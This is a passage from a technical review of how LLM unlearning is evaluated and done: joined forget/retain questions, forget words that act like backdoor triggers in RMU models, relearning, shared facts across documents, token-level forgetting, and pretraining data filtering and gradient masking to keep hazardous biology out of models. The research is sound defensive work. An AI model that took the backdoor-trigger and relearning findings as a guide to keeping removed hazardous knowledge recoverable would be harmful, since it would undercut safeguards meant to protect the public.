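Hu and colleagues conclude that simple approaches did better on average than more recent ones. On joined questions, gradient ascent with the KL penalty beat NPO with the same penalty on all four sources. Without the penalty, each method did better on two sources. But gradient ascent with the penalty also left more of the forget answers intact on every source, so its better retention may only mean that it changed the model less. On RWKU, the five methods rank in the same order by joined score as by how much of the forget answers survived. A fair comparison would first tune the methods to forget equally well, as Chang and Lee did in their study of retain sets.

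BLUR also tests relearning. Further training on harmless text often brought back some of the forgotten answers, and it generally brought back more when the text was closer to the target.

#### Would the original model do any better?

A joined question may be harder for any model, including one that has unlearned nothing. The original Llama-2-7b, which Hu and colleagues used for Harry Potter, was not specifically trained to follow instructions and might answer only the first question. A model that answers both must split its response between them, and may phrase the second answer differently than it would if asked that question alone.

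Settling this requires the original models' recall on joined questions, which Hu and colleagues don't give. One of their examples suggests that it would be well below 1. When asked only about Euler's theorem in number theory, the original Zephyr-7B began with a statement about a prime p and an integer a. When the same question followed one about cloning a norovirus, it began with a number n that is the product of several primes. The two openings have few words in common, so the original model would have lower recall here too.

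On Harry Potter, the joined score was between 41% and 50% of the score for the retain question alone for all five methods. If the original model kept only half of its own wording on joined questions, that would explain most of the drop. The similar ratios are consistent with the joined format being the main cause, but a weakness shared by all five methods would produce the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues do report perplexity for the original models, so it provides a partial control. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a response is to the original model, and it tends to rise when text becomes garbled. On WMDP, joining the questions raised it from 1.4 to 2.1 for the original model and from 108 to 574 after gradient ascent. On both WMDP and Harry Potter, perplexity rose more after all five unlearning methods than it did for the original model, so in these cases unlearning does seem to have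 made joined questions harder. On RWKU, it rose more only for SCRUB and NPO without the penalty, and it fell for the other three methods. A fall doesn't always mean better responses, though, since a model that repeats one sentence over and over can have low perplexity.

TOFU would be the best benchmark for a proper control, because researchers can train a reference model without the forgotten authors and ask it every joined question. Thaker and colleagues' single example shows that such a model can answer correctly, but not how often it would.

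### A forgotten word in an unrelated question

A question can also mention the target without requiring any knowledge of it. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. In college biology, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for an RMU model and by 2 for the original Zephyr-7B. Across all MMLU subjects, it fell by 27 and 12 points, so only about 15 points of RMU's loss can clearly be attributed to unlearning.

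The original model's 12-point fall is odd, because replacing a plausible wrong answer with an irrelevant one should make a question easier, if it has any effect. Accuracy did rise, by about 4 to 5 points with all five methods, when Hu and colleagues repeated the test with models that had unlearned TOFU authors. In that test, they replaced a wrong answer with a random choice from a list of terms typical of the forget data.

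With WMDP, the results depended on the unlearning method. An RMU model's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points. This is better evidence than the joined questions provide, because the models answered the same altered questions and only RMU's score fell sharply. RMU's drop was much smaller than in the earlier test, perhaps because a random term from the list is often rarer in the forget data than "SARS-CoV-2". Scores also appeared stable for models that had unlearned Harry Potter, but four of the five already scored 26% to 28%, so they had almost no room to fall.

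The way RMU works makes this result understandable. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z_f-c\,u\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z_r-z_r^{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The first term pushes the internal representations of forget texts, $z_f$, towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c. The second keeps the representations of retain texts, $z_r$, close to their original values. The two α's are weights. If a word appears often in the forget data but hardly ever in the retain data, the second term does little to preserve its representations. Dang and colleagues compare such a word to the trigger in a *backdoor attack*, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a particular word. The RMU model that produced gibberish whenever a question contained "Challenger"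 fits this description.

They also offer a theorem, which assumes that a forget word shifts the model's representation of a harmless question by a small random amount ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η in every direction. If J describes how strongly the output depends on the representation, the output changes by roughly $J^{\top}\varepsilon$, which has covariance $\eta J^{\top}J$, so a larger shift makes the answer less stable. But the same calculation applies to a model that has unlearned nothing. To show that unlearning makes answers less stable, researchers have to measure whether it increases the size of the shift or the model's sensitivity to it.

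Dang and colleagues argue that NPO and similar methods share the weakness, because these methods raise the loss on forget texts, and so does adding random noise to the texts' representations. But a method can raise the loss without adding noise, so this doesn't show that these methods work that way. The stable multiple-choice scores of NPO models in BLUR also count against a general claim, at least for this kind of question.

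Their proposed fix adds small random noise to the representations of retain texts during training, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the noise. They report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust to forget words and preserves the models' performance on the usual forget and retain tests.

### Questions with no agreed label

Each half of a joined question has a clear label, but some questions can't be divided this way. Hu and colleagues give this example: "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" Doctors use the toxin as a medicine, and an attacker could use it as a weapon. If a company has applied unlearning to a model's knowledge of biological weapons, an evaluator could count a correct answer as either successful retention or failed forgetting.

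The two standards of unlearning resolve only part of the disagreement. Under the data-level standard, whether the model should answer depends on which documents the company wanted to remove. A model retrained without WMDP's research papers could still learn about Botox from medical websites, and should then answer. Under the knowledge-level standard, it depends on the wording of the request. A request to remove knowledge useful for building weapons wouldn't cover the fact that the toxin treats migraines, because knowing this doesn't help anyone produce it. A request to remove everything about dangerous toxins would. A question about how manufacturers purify the toxin for medical use would be harder to label, because the answer could help both a pharmacist and an attacker.

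Some unlearning methods resolve this conflict by default. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe their earlier method UNLEARN, which estimates the part of the model's parameters that the forget and retain tasks share and removes only what is unique to the forget task. Such a method favors retention wherever the two tasks overlap. That is reasonable when the model is meant to forget a writer's biography, but a cautious developer might prefer to favor forgetting when the topic is weapons.

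BLUR's large tests contain few questions of this kind because Hu and colleagues deliberately paired unrelated forget and retain questions. For RWKU, they rejected the benchmark's own neighbour questions because unlearning a person might legitimately affect the answers. The overlap is therefore mostly that the two questions appear in the same prompt, and an engineer could avoid much of it with software that splits a numbered list and sends each question to the model separately.

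Splitting would not help with another 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring reflect the corrupting influence of power. Hu and colleagues gave these questions to models that had unlearned only Harry Potter. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to give each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for revealing nothing about Harry Potter and one for giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got 5 for forgetting, but more than 80% scored below 3 for retention.

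These scores have the same gap as those for the joined questions, because the ratings cover only the unlearned models. The original Llama-2-7b was not very good at the task either. It claimed that the One Ring is not a physical object in its answer about the wand and the ring. The gradient-ascent model only repeated the question and received the highest score for forgetting. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how a model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should reply. It could discuss the ring and say it doesn't know the wand, or invent something about the wand, as a retrained model might.

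Recent work has mostly used separate questions to test forgotten and retained knowledge. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) unlearns 50 of RWKU's famous people together, then measures forgetting on those people and retention on their neighbours. In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues also score forget and retain questions separately, but some of their retain questions share words or sentence form with the target. Ling and colleagues came closer to a mixed test by putting a WMDP example before each MMLU question, although they scored only the MMLU answer.

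When separate questions test forgotten and retained knowledge, an evaluator knows what a wrong answer means. If a model fails a joined question about the wand and the ring, the cause could be successful forgetting, lost knowledge of the ring or an inability to compare two things. SUITE's shared-word questions avoid this ambiguity and can detect a model that reacts to a single word. But an evaluator still needs joined questions to detect a model that refuses a whole message because half of it concerns a forgotten author.

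## What happens when forget and retain material share the same text?

A user can ask about forgotten and retained knowledge in one message, and the two can also overlap in the training data. A hospital letter that gives the novelist's diagnosis may also name her latest book, so the company has to remove the diagnosis and keep the book's title. The diagnosis may also appear in a published interview that the company is allowed to keep, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the model should lose the fact at all. Researchers call both kinds of overlap *entanglement*.

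### Facts learned from the same paragraph

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, unlearning some facts about a TOFU author caused little forgetting of other facts about the same author, perhaps because the model had learned each fact from its own question-answer pair. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tests how much unlearning depends on how facts are grouped in training texts.

The researchers fine-tuned models on the same fictitious facts in three formats: a separate text for each fact, one paragraph per person that often put several facts in a sentence, and one paragraph per person that gave each fact its own sentence. They used 862 facts about 100 people from Wu and colleagues' fictitious families, and a second dataset based on TOFU's fictitious authors. They then tried to remove either facts scattered across many people or everything about a few people.

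To score the results, they ran each unlearning method at increasing strength. Let u be the share of the target knowledge that remains and r(u) the share of the other knowledge that remains at that point. The score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{Norm-AUC}=\int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, so the forgetting isn't selective. If the curve had the form $r(u)=u^a$ and an area of 0.63, the model would keep about 67% of the other knowledge when half of the target is gone. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent and then for task vectors.

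| Training format | Forget set | Llama 2 7B, families | Gemma 2 2B, families | Qwen3 4B, families | Llama 2 7B, TOFU | Qwen3 4B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text | Scattered facts | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Mixed paragraph | Scattered facts | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Mixed paragraph | Whole people | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
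| One fact per sentence | Scattered facts | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.56 | – | – |

When the models had learned from mixed paragraphs, removing scattered facts was barely selective or not selective at all. The clearest exception was gradient ascent with Llama on TOFU, which scored 0.58. The same facts were easier to separate when each had its own text, so the difficulty isn't simply that they are about the same person. A retention loss didn't solve the problem. With GradDiff, Llama scored 0.47 on TOFU after learning from mixed paragraphs and 0.64 after learning from single-fact texts.

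The researchers suggest that a model trained on mixed paragraphs ties all the facts about a person to its internal representation of the person's name. Another possible cause is that their forget data stated one fact at a time, so it resembled the other two formats more than the mixed paragraphs.

Even the higher scores are poor in absolute terms. Before unlearning, Llama's probability for facts in general was about 0.68. Once gradient ascent had lowered its probability for the target family facts to 0.10, its probability for the retained facts was 0.15 with single-fact texts, 0.19 with one fact per sentence, and 0.11 with mixed paragraphs. It was also 0.11 when whole people were removed, so that forget set no longer had an advantage.

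### Choosing which words to forget

Engineers rarely get to choose how a model's training texts were written, but they can apply the forgetting loss to only some of the words in a text. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, choose the words by comparing two assistant models. One is trained on all the data and the other only on the retain data. The method selects a token $t_i$ if the probabilities they give it differ by more than a threshold γ:

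$$\big|p_{\text{all}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})-p_{\text{retain}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})\big|>\gamma.$$

Suppose a letter about the novelist includes the words "that she has diabetes and lives alone", and the threshold is 0.8. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | that | she | has | diabetes | and | lives | alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all data | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
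| Trained on retain data | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Only "diabetes" passes the threshold. Wan and colleagues then include two tokens on each side, to remove the whole phrase. This brings back "she" and "and", the kind of word the method is supposed to spare. (Their printed algorithm drops the unselected words after "diabetes" again, which would leave "she has diabetes".)

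The method also trains on the retain data, so GradDiff is the natural comparison. The assistants were either simple n-gram models, which count word sequences, or language models.

| Method | News: target knowledge | News: retained knowledge | TOFU: overlap with target answers | TOFU: retained authors | TOFU: world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
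| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Selective, n-gram assistants | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Selective, language-model assistants | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Selection barely weakened forgetting, but it did little to improve retention on MUSE's news articles. The model still lost almost two-thirds of its score on retained knowledge, and its MMLU accuracy was at best 26%, about what guessing gives. Selection helped more with TOFU's retained authors. Scores on world facts were lower, but closer to the original model's. The forgetting was also crude. When asked about a poll in one of the forgotten articles, a model produced "7 said said said" and kept repeating itself, which a retrained model would be unlikely to do.

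Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, select words without training assistant models on the data. They either ask ChatGPT-4 to mark the unwanted words or hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it. A word counts as general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly and as unwanted otherwise. This test measures how predictable a word is, not how sensitive it is, so DistilBERT would probably predict "that" and miss "diabetes", but it could easily miss "lives" too.

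Selection alone did not protect the model. In a TOFU test with 10 authors to forget, ordinary NPO lowered model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. With ChatGPT-4's selection, utility still fell by 74%. The general words became less likely even though the forgetting loss no longer applied to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on both groups of words:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(z_{\text{ref}}(\hat y)-z_\theta(\hat y)\big)\Big)\;-\;\log P_\theta(\bar y\mid x).$$

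ŷ stands for the unwanted words, ȳ for the general words and x for the prompt. The z's are the scores that the original and current models give the unwanted words before conversion to probabilities, σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. The first term lowers the unwanted words' own scores, whereas NPO can also make them less likely by raising the scores of other words. The second term trains the model to keep the general words. Zhou and colleagues report forget quality comparable to NPO's with much higher utility.

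The second term makes selection mistakes more serious. In the sentence "she injects insulin for her diabetes", DistilBERT might well predict the last word correctly and label it general. Training would then reinforce the diagnosis it was meant to remove.

Later methods give tokens different weights instead of sorting them into two groups. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) base the weights on the model's uncertainty about the next token, because they find that informative tokens tend to have higher uncertainty than structural ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the weights from conflicts between forgetting a token and preserving the retain data.

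Comparing a text with the retain data also determines what happens to facts that appear in both, even if no one chose that outcome. If the novelist's interview is in the retain data, the assistant trained on that data may also predict "diabetes". If it does, the difference falls below the threshold, and Wan and colleagues' method leaves the diagnosis alone. An n-gram assistant would predict "diabetes" only if the interview used nearly the same words as the text, since it uses only the few words before each token.

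### Why a model may be right to remember

Suppose a newspaper asks a company to remove an article about an earthquake in Tokyo, and Wikipedia describes the same earthquake in different words. A model retrained without the article would still learn the earthquake's size and date from Wikipedia. By the data-level standard, an unlearned model should therefore lose the article's wording but keep those facts.

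*DUSK* tests this with 120 fictitious professors and five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. All five documents describe the same 60 professors, and each also describes 12 who appear in no other document. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tried to make it unlearn one. The table shows some of their results. The scores for facts measure overlap with the right answers.

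| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Recall of the shared facts is as good in the retrained model as in the original, but every unlearning method damaged it. Relative to the retrained model, eight of the nine methods damaged recall of shared facts more than recall of facts found only in the retained documents, probably because the forget data directly trains the model against the shared facts. RMU damaged both about equally. Most methods also stopped the model from reproducing the removed document's wording but left many of the facts unique to that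 document intact. This result might satisfy a complaint about copied text, but it fails a request to remove those facts.

The comparison between methods is less reliable. The researchers stopped each method after the first pass in which its score on the retained documents' own facts fell below 70. They intended this to equalise the damage, but the final scores ranged from 50.7 to 69.6. NPO's better score on shared facts may partly reflect that it stopped closer to 70. Every shared fact appears in all five documents, so the benchmark doesn't test facts with only one other source.

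Shared facts also complicate tests of whether a model was trained on a document. A model retrained without the document should still predict it better than a document about professors who don't appear in its training data, because the other four documents cover 60 of the removed document's 72 professors. An engineer who tried to make the model predict both equally poorly would have to remove shared knowledge.

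### How many of MUSE's target facts are shared?

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for facts shared by the forget and retain texts in MUSE. Their tool, LUCID, turns the two sets of text into two knowledge graphs, in which each fact is a triple such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". LUCID deletes a triple from the forget graph if the retain graph contains exactly the same triple. A language model then writes roughly four questions about each remaining fact, using the original passage as context.

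About a third of the target facts were shared. LUCID reduced the news facts from 24,763 to 16,912 and the Harry Potter facts from 41,123 to 27,254. These counts are approximate because exact matching misses reworded facts, and a manual check of 100 passages from each collection found that only 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples were accurate.

Jiang and colleagues then tested unlearned news models on 126,224 questions about all the facts and 69,609 about the unshared ones. The table gives the average ROUGE score and the share of answers that contained the whole reference answer, calculated from their counts. "KL" again marks a penalty for departing from the original model on retain data.

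| Method | ROUGE: all facts → unshared facts | Complete answers: all facts → unshared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.24 → 0.20 | 10.5% → 5.3% |
| NPO + KL | 0.24 → 0.20 | 10.5% → 5.4% |
| NPO + retention loss | 0.25 → 0.21 | 12.3% → 6.4% |
| Task vectors | 0.28 → 0.22 | 14.4% → 7.0% |

Shared facts therefore made forgetting look less successful than it was. Jiang and colleagues write at one point that shared facts lead evaluators to overestimate forgetting, but a higher score here means that the model remembers more. They also report that the number of complete answers fell by 71% to 73%. Part of that drop occurred because fewer questions were asked, and the proportion of complete answers fell by about half.

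Excluding shared facts doesn't remove every fact a model may legitimately know. In one illustration, an unlearned model still gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. Llama 2 had probably learned this before it was trained on any BBC articles, but LUCID compares the forget data only with MUSE's retain data.

The questions also cover much more than the model had learned. Before unlearning, it gave complete answers to only 4,688 of the 69,609 questions (6.7%), so most of the test can't show forgetting by this measure. After gradient ascent with the KL penalty, it gave complete answers to 5.3%, a much smaller drop than that score alone suggests.

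MUSE has only 100 knowledge questions for each collection. Jiang and colleagues matched the people, places and things in the book questions to 2,922 facts in the forget graph, and only 473 remained after they removed shared facts. They conclude that many of MUSE's questions test knowledge the model should keep. These fact counts don't show how many questions do so, because a single question that mentions Harry and Ron can match dozens of facts about the pair.

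### Varying the text and the overlap

In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang varied the form of MUSE's forget data and its overlap with the retain data. They used the raw text, a pruned version that cut redundant words and kept about three-quarters of the text, and a list of triples. They also grouped the retain data by how many of its people, places and things appeared in the forget data. The table shows the percentage loss of target knowledge, followed by that of retained knowledge, after gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

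| Forget text | Retain data used in training | News: target / retained | Books: target / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Low overlap | 50.4 / 34.1 | 82.3 / 53.1 |
| Raw | High overlap | 55.9 / 45.2 | 82.2 / 50.8 |
| Raw | All | 47.9 / 24.9 | 82.8 / 53.9 |
| Pruned | Low overlap | 48.0 / 28.4 | 79.4 / 43.7 |
| Pruned | High overlap | 57.7 / 35.7 | 78.8 / 48.7 |
| Pruned | All | 48.2 / 28.9 | 76.1 / 34.2 |
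| Triples | Low overlap | 42.4 / 25.2 | 23.8 / 13.4 |
| Triples | High overlap | 39.2 / 21.2 | 32.6 / 17.5 |
| Triples | All | 43.6 / 16.5 | 55.0 / 18.6 |

Pruning helped most with the books. With all the retain data, it reduced forgetting by about 7 points and the loss of retained knowledge by about 20 points. Triples preserved the most knowledge but removed much less of the target, even though those runs made twice as many passes over the data. Triples contain far fewer tokens, so these runs may still have involved less training.

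The news results are weaker than Xiong and colleagues suggest. Pruned text clearly improved forgetting only when used with the high-overlap retain data. They also describe that combination as better at both forgetting and retention than raw text with all the retain data, but it lost more retained knowledge (35.7% against 24.9%).

After unlearning on the news articles, the models lost more on low-overlap questions than on high-overlap ones. The two studies measure different things, so this does not necessarily contradict *DUSK*, where losses were largest on shared facts. Xiong and colleagues count two articles about the same minister as high-overlap even if the articles have no fact in common.

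### Forget, keep or exclude

When facts appear in both the forget and retain material, a benchmark can require the model to forget them, require it to keep them, or leave them out of the test. Suppose 30 of 100 questions about a document concern shared facts. After unlearning, models X and Y each still answer 5 of the other 70 correctly, but X answers 27 of the shared questions and Y answers 3. Y scores better if the benchmark requires forgetting the shared facts, X scores better if it requires keeping them, and the two tie if it leaves them out.

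| Rule for shared facts | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 32 of 100 remembered | 8 of 100 remembered | Y |
| Keep | 5 of 70 remembered, 27 of 30 kept | 5 of 70 remembered, 3 of 30 kept | X |
| Exclude | 5 of 70 remembered | 5 of 70 remembered | Neither |

Forgetting shared facts suits knowledge-level requests, such as removing instructions for making a weapon, because it doesn't matter where the model learned them. The developer must then also remove those facts from the retain data, since training on them would counteract the unlearning.

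Keeping facts that appear in both the forget and retain material suits requests to delete a particular document and copyright complaints about wording. DUSK requires the model to keep these shared facts but lose the removed document's phrasing. CoTAEval, an earlier copyright benchmark, also requires the model to keep facts that only the removed text contains. MUSE's forget questions make no exception for shared facts, although its retrained reference model can learn them from the retain data.

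*Excluding* shared facts, as LUCID does, is useful for comparing how well methods remove what is unique to a document, especially when nobody can train a reference model. But it gives X and Y the same score, although Y has lost most of the shared knowledge. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting results on the shared facts separately, which also lets readers with different purposes decide how to count them.

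As with supporting facts, the case for keeping a shared fact depends on where its other source came from. If that source is a leaked copy of the novelist's hospital letter that the company failed to find, keeping shared facts would leave her diagnosis in the model only because someone had leaked it.

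## What happens when the line is drawn before or during training?

The methods discussed so far start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can instead leave the labelled text out of the training data, which is called *data filtering*. They can also train on that text but steer what the model learns from it into a reserved group of parameters, then delete those parameters.

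Both approaches suit planned removals, such as dangerous biology, better than a request like the novelist's, which would arrive after training. Both also need the same boundary as later unlearning, so someone has to sort billions of words of training data into text to forget, adjacent text and everything else. But they give researchers comparison models that later unlearning usually lacks, because a filtered model is a retrained reference for a whole field of knowledge.

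### Leaving texts out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the biology that WMDP covers. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget data. Their filter flags documents containing at least two of these terms. It can drop all flagged documents or pass them to a classifier, which the team trained on examples of hazard-related biology, ordinary biology and general text.

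Both filters dropped every suspect document during the main part of training, removing 8.42% of the total. They differed only in the final 50 billion tokens, where the broad filter again dropped every suspect document (9.36%) and the narrow one used the classifier and dropped 4.96%. The two models therefore had the same filter for about ten-elevenths of their training, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a narrower boundary.

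The filters also removed much harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology filter had 98% recall and 44% precision, meaning it caught nearly all of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Filtering the training data reduced accuracy to chance when the options were hidden and also lowered it on the multiple-choice version.

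They tested neighbouring knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They report that filtering had only minor effects on their general tests, which include these questions, and no apparent overall harm to performance outside biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both the biology and non-biology scores because those subjects overlap with WMDP. RMU did heavy damage to Zephyr-7B in virology, so the test omits the adjacent subject most likely to be harmed.

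The filtered models still did well on questions about hazard-related biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models treated with *circuit breaking*, a later unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text, resisted answering even when given the passage. Filtering seems to leave a gap in a model's knowledge without causing the malfunctions that the RMU models showed when the topic came up.

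### Steering knowledge into removable parameters

Filtering fails when the labels miss unwanted documents, because the model learns from every one that gets through. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to reduce this problem by multiplying the gradients from each training text by a mask that depends on the text. The mask values are usually 1, which lets a gradient through, or 0, which blocks it. An engineer can use the masks to confine what the model learns from biology articles to one region of the network.

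Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*, or SGTM. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the forget data. In their larger model, this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word's representation further. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

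- **Text labelled as forget data** runs through the whole model. The method computes all the gradients but sets those of the unreserved parameters to zero, so only the reserved part changes.
- **Text confidently labelled as retain data** runs through the model with the reserved part switched off. The rest of the model therefore learns to work without it.
- **Unlabelled text** trains all the parameters in the ordinary way.

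After training, the engineer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently. If the steering has worked, most of the unwanted knowledge disappears with them.

The earlier method put its masks on the signals passing between layers. According to Shilov and colleagues, this also disturbs the gradients of parameters that should learn normally and lets some information from the forget data into the rest of the model. In their test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier method finished with losses similar to those a filtered model had reached only a fifth of the way through training.

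### Three groups of Wikipedia articles

For that test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classification service scores articles against 64 topics, and the team assigned each article to its highest-scoring topic. The biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, became the forget data. The adjacent group covered medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The general group covered culture, geography, history and society. Physics, mathematics and other sciences stayed in the training data but belonged to none of the three test groups.

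Giving each article a single label forces some arbitrary choices. An article on antibiotics could reasonably go under biology, medicine or chemistry, and would contain material from the other two in any case. SGTM therefore treated only a random 10% of the non-biology articles as confident retain data and left the other 90% unlabelled.

The team compared SGTM against two data filters. The narrow one dropped only the biology articles, and the broad one also dropped all three adjacent subjects. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data did more of their training on the remaining articles.

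Because a given change in loss is harder to achieve at some levels than at others, Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into an amount of computation. They trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and, for each group of articles, fitted a curve relating loss ℓ to training compute C:

$$\ell=\alpha C^{-\beta},\qquad \text{penalty}=1-\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{actual}}}.$$

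Here α and β are fitted constants, and $C_{\text{equivalent}}$ is the compute at which ordinary training would reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means that an unfiltered model would do equally well with 62% of the compute. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
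| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(The paper also gives SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6%.)

Widening the filter raised the penalty on adjacent subjects by 60 points and the penalty on biology by one. That one point reduced the equivalent compute for biology by a fifth, from 5% to 4% of the original, but this is still too small a gain to justify losing most of what the model would have learned about medicine, chemistry and the environment. A developer who removed adjacent subjects as a precaution would need a strong reason to think the remaining biology was dangerous.

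SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to adjacent subjects than the broad filter, but far more than the narrow one. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, at any given loss on adjacent subjects, SGTM had the highest loss on biology. They compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when those models had higher losses on both biology and adjacent subjects. The comparison shows that SGTM's result isn't just due to a generally worse model. But a developer who wants a model that is good at medicine would compare finished models, and might well accept slightly weaker removal of biology in exchange for a penalty of 7% instead of 38%.

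The team repeated the experiment with military history as the target and history, biography and transport as the adjacent subjects. The pattern was similar, so it doesn't depend on how biology relates to medicine.

### Hiding words instead of documents

A filter can also remove only part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with skipping or hiding only the medical words. For example, the filter could keep all of an article about growing vegetables indoors except a phrase about foodborne illness.

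For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering words did less damage to biology than filtering documents. It also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly at scale. An unfiltered model could match the largest word-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss in the retained subjects, although their caption to the same results notes a slight drop in biology for the word-filtered models. Other subjects showed no drop.

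Finer filtering requires more precise labels. The word "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security, so the classifier has to use the text on both sides of it. Even then, it recognises words about medicine, which aren't always the words that teach a model medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the classifier could miss some influential text that doesn't look medical.

### What labelling errors do

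Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of words. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold for calling a word medical, which catches more of the target but also removes more harmless text. Larger models were less affected by this loss because they could learn the retained subjects from the remaining text, but more aggressive filtering still lowered performance on all subjects.

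Shilov and colleagues measured how SGTM copes with missing labels in a simpler setting. They trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They then asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to reach the same loss on Spanish:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}.$$

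A filter has a leakage of 1, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. When SGTM missed 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens), the 64-million-parameter model learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Leakage was lower in larger models.

The likely explanation is *absorption*. Once the labelled Spanish stories have made the reserved parameters good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mainly change those parameters too. Gradient measurements supported this. But English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, whereas medical and biology articles share much vocabulary and many facts. Absorption could then pull legitimate medical knowledge into the reserved part, which the engineer will delete. This may be one reason for SGTM's high penalty on adjacent subjects, although Shilov and colleagues didn't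 test it directly.

SGTM is also not always better than filtering. With perfect labels, there would be no missed text for it to absorb, and its loss on English was higher than filtering's at most of the error rates the team tried.

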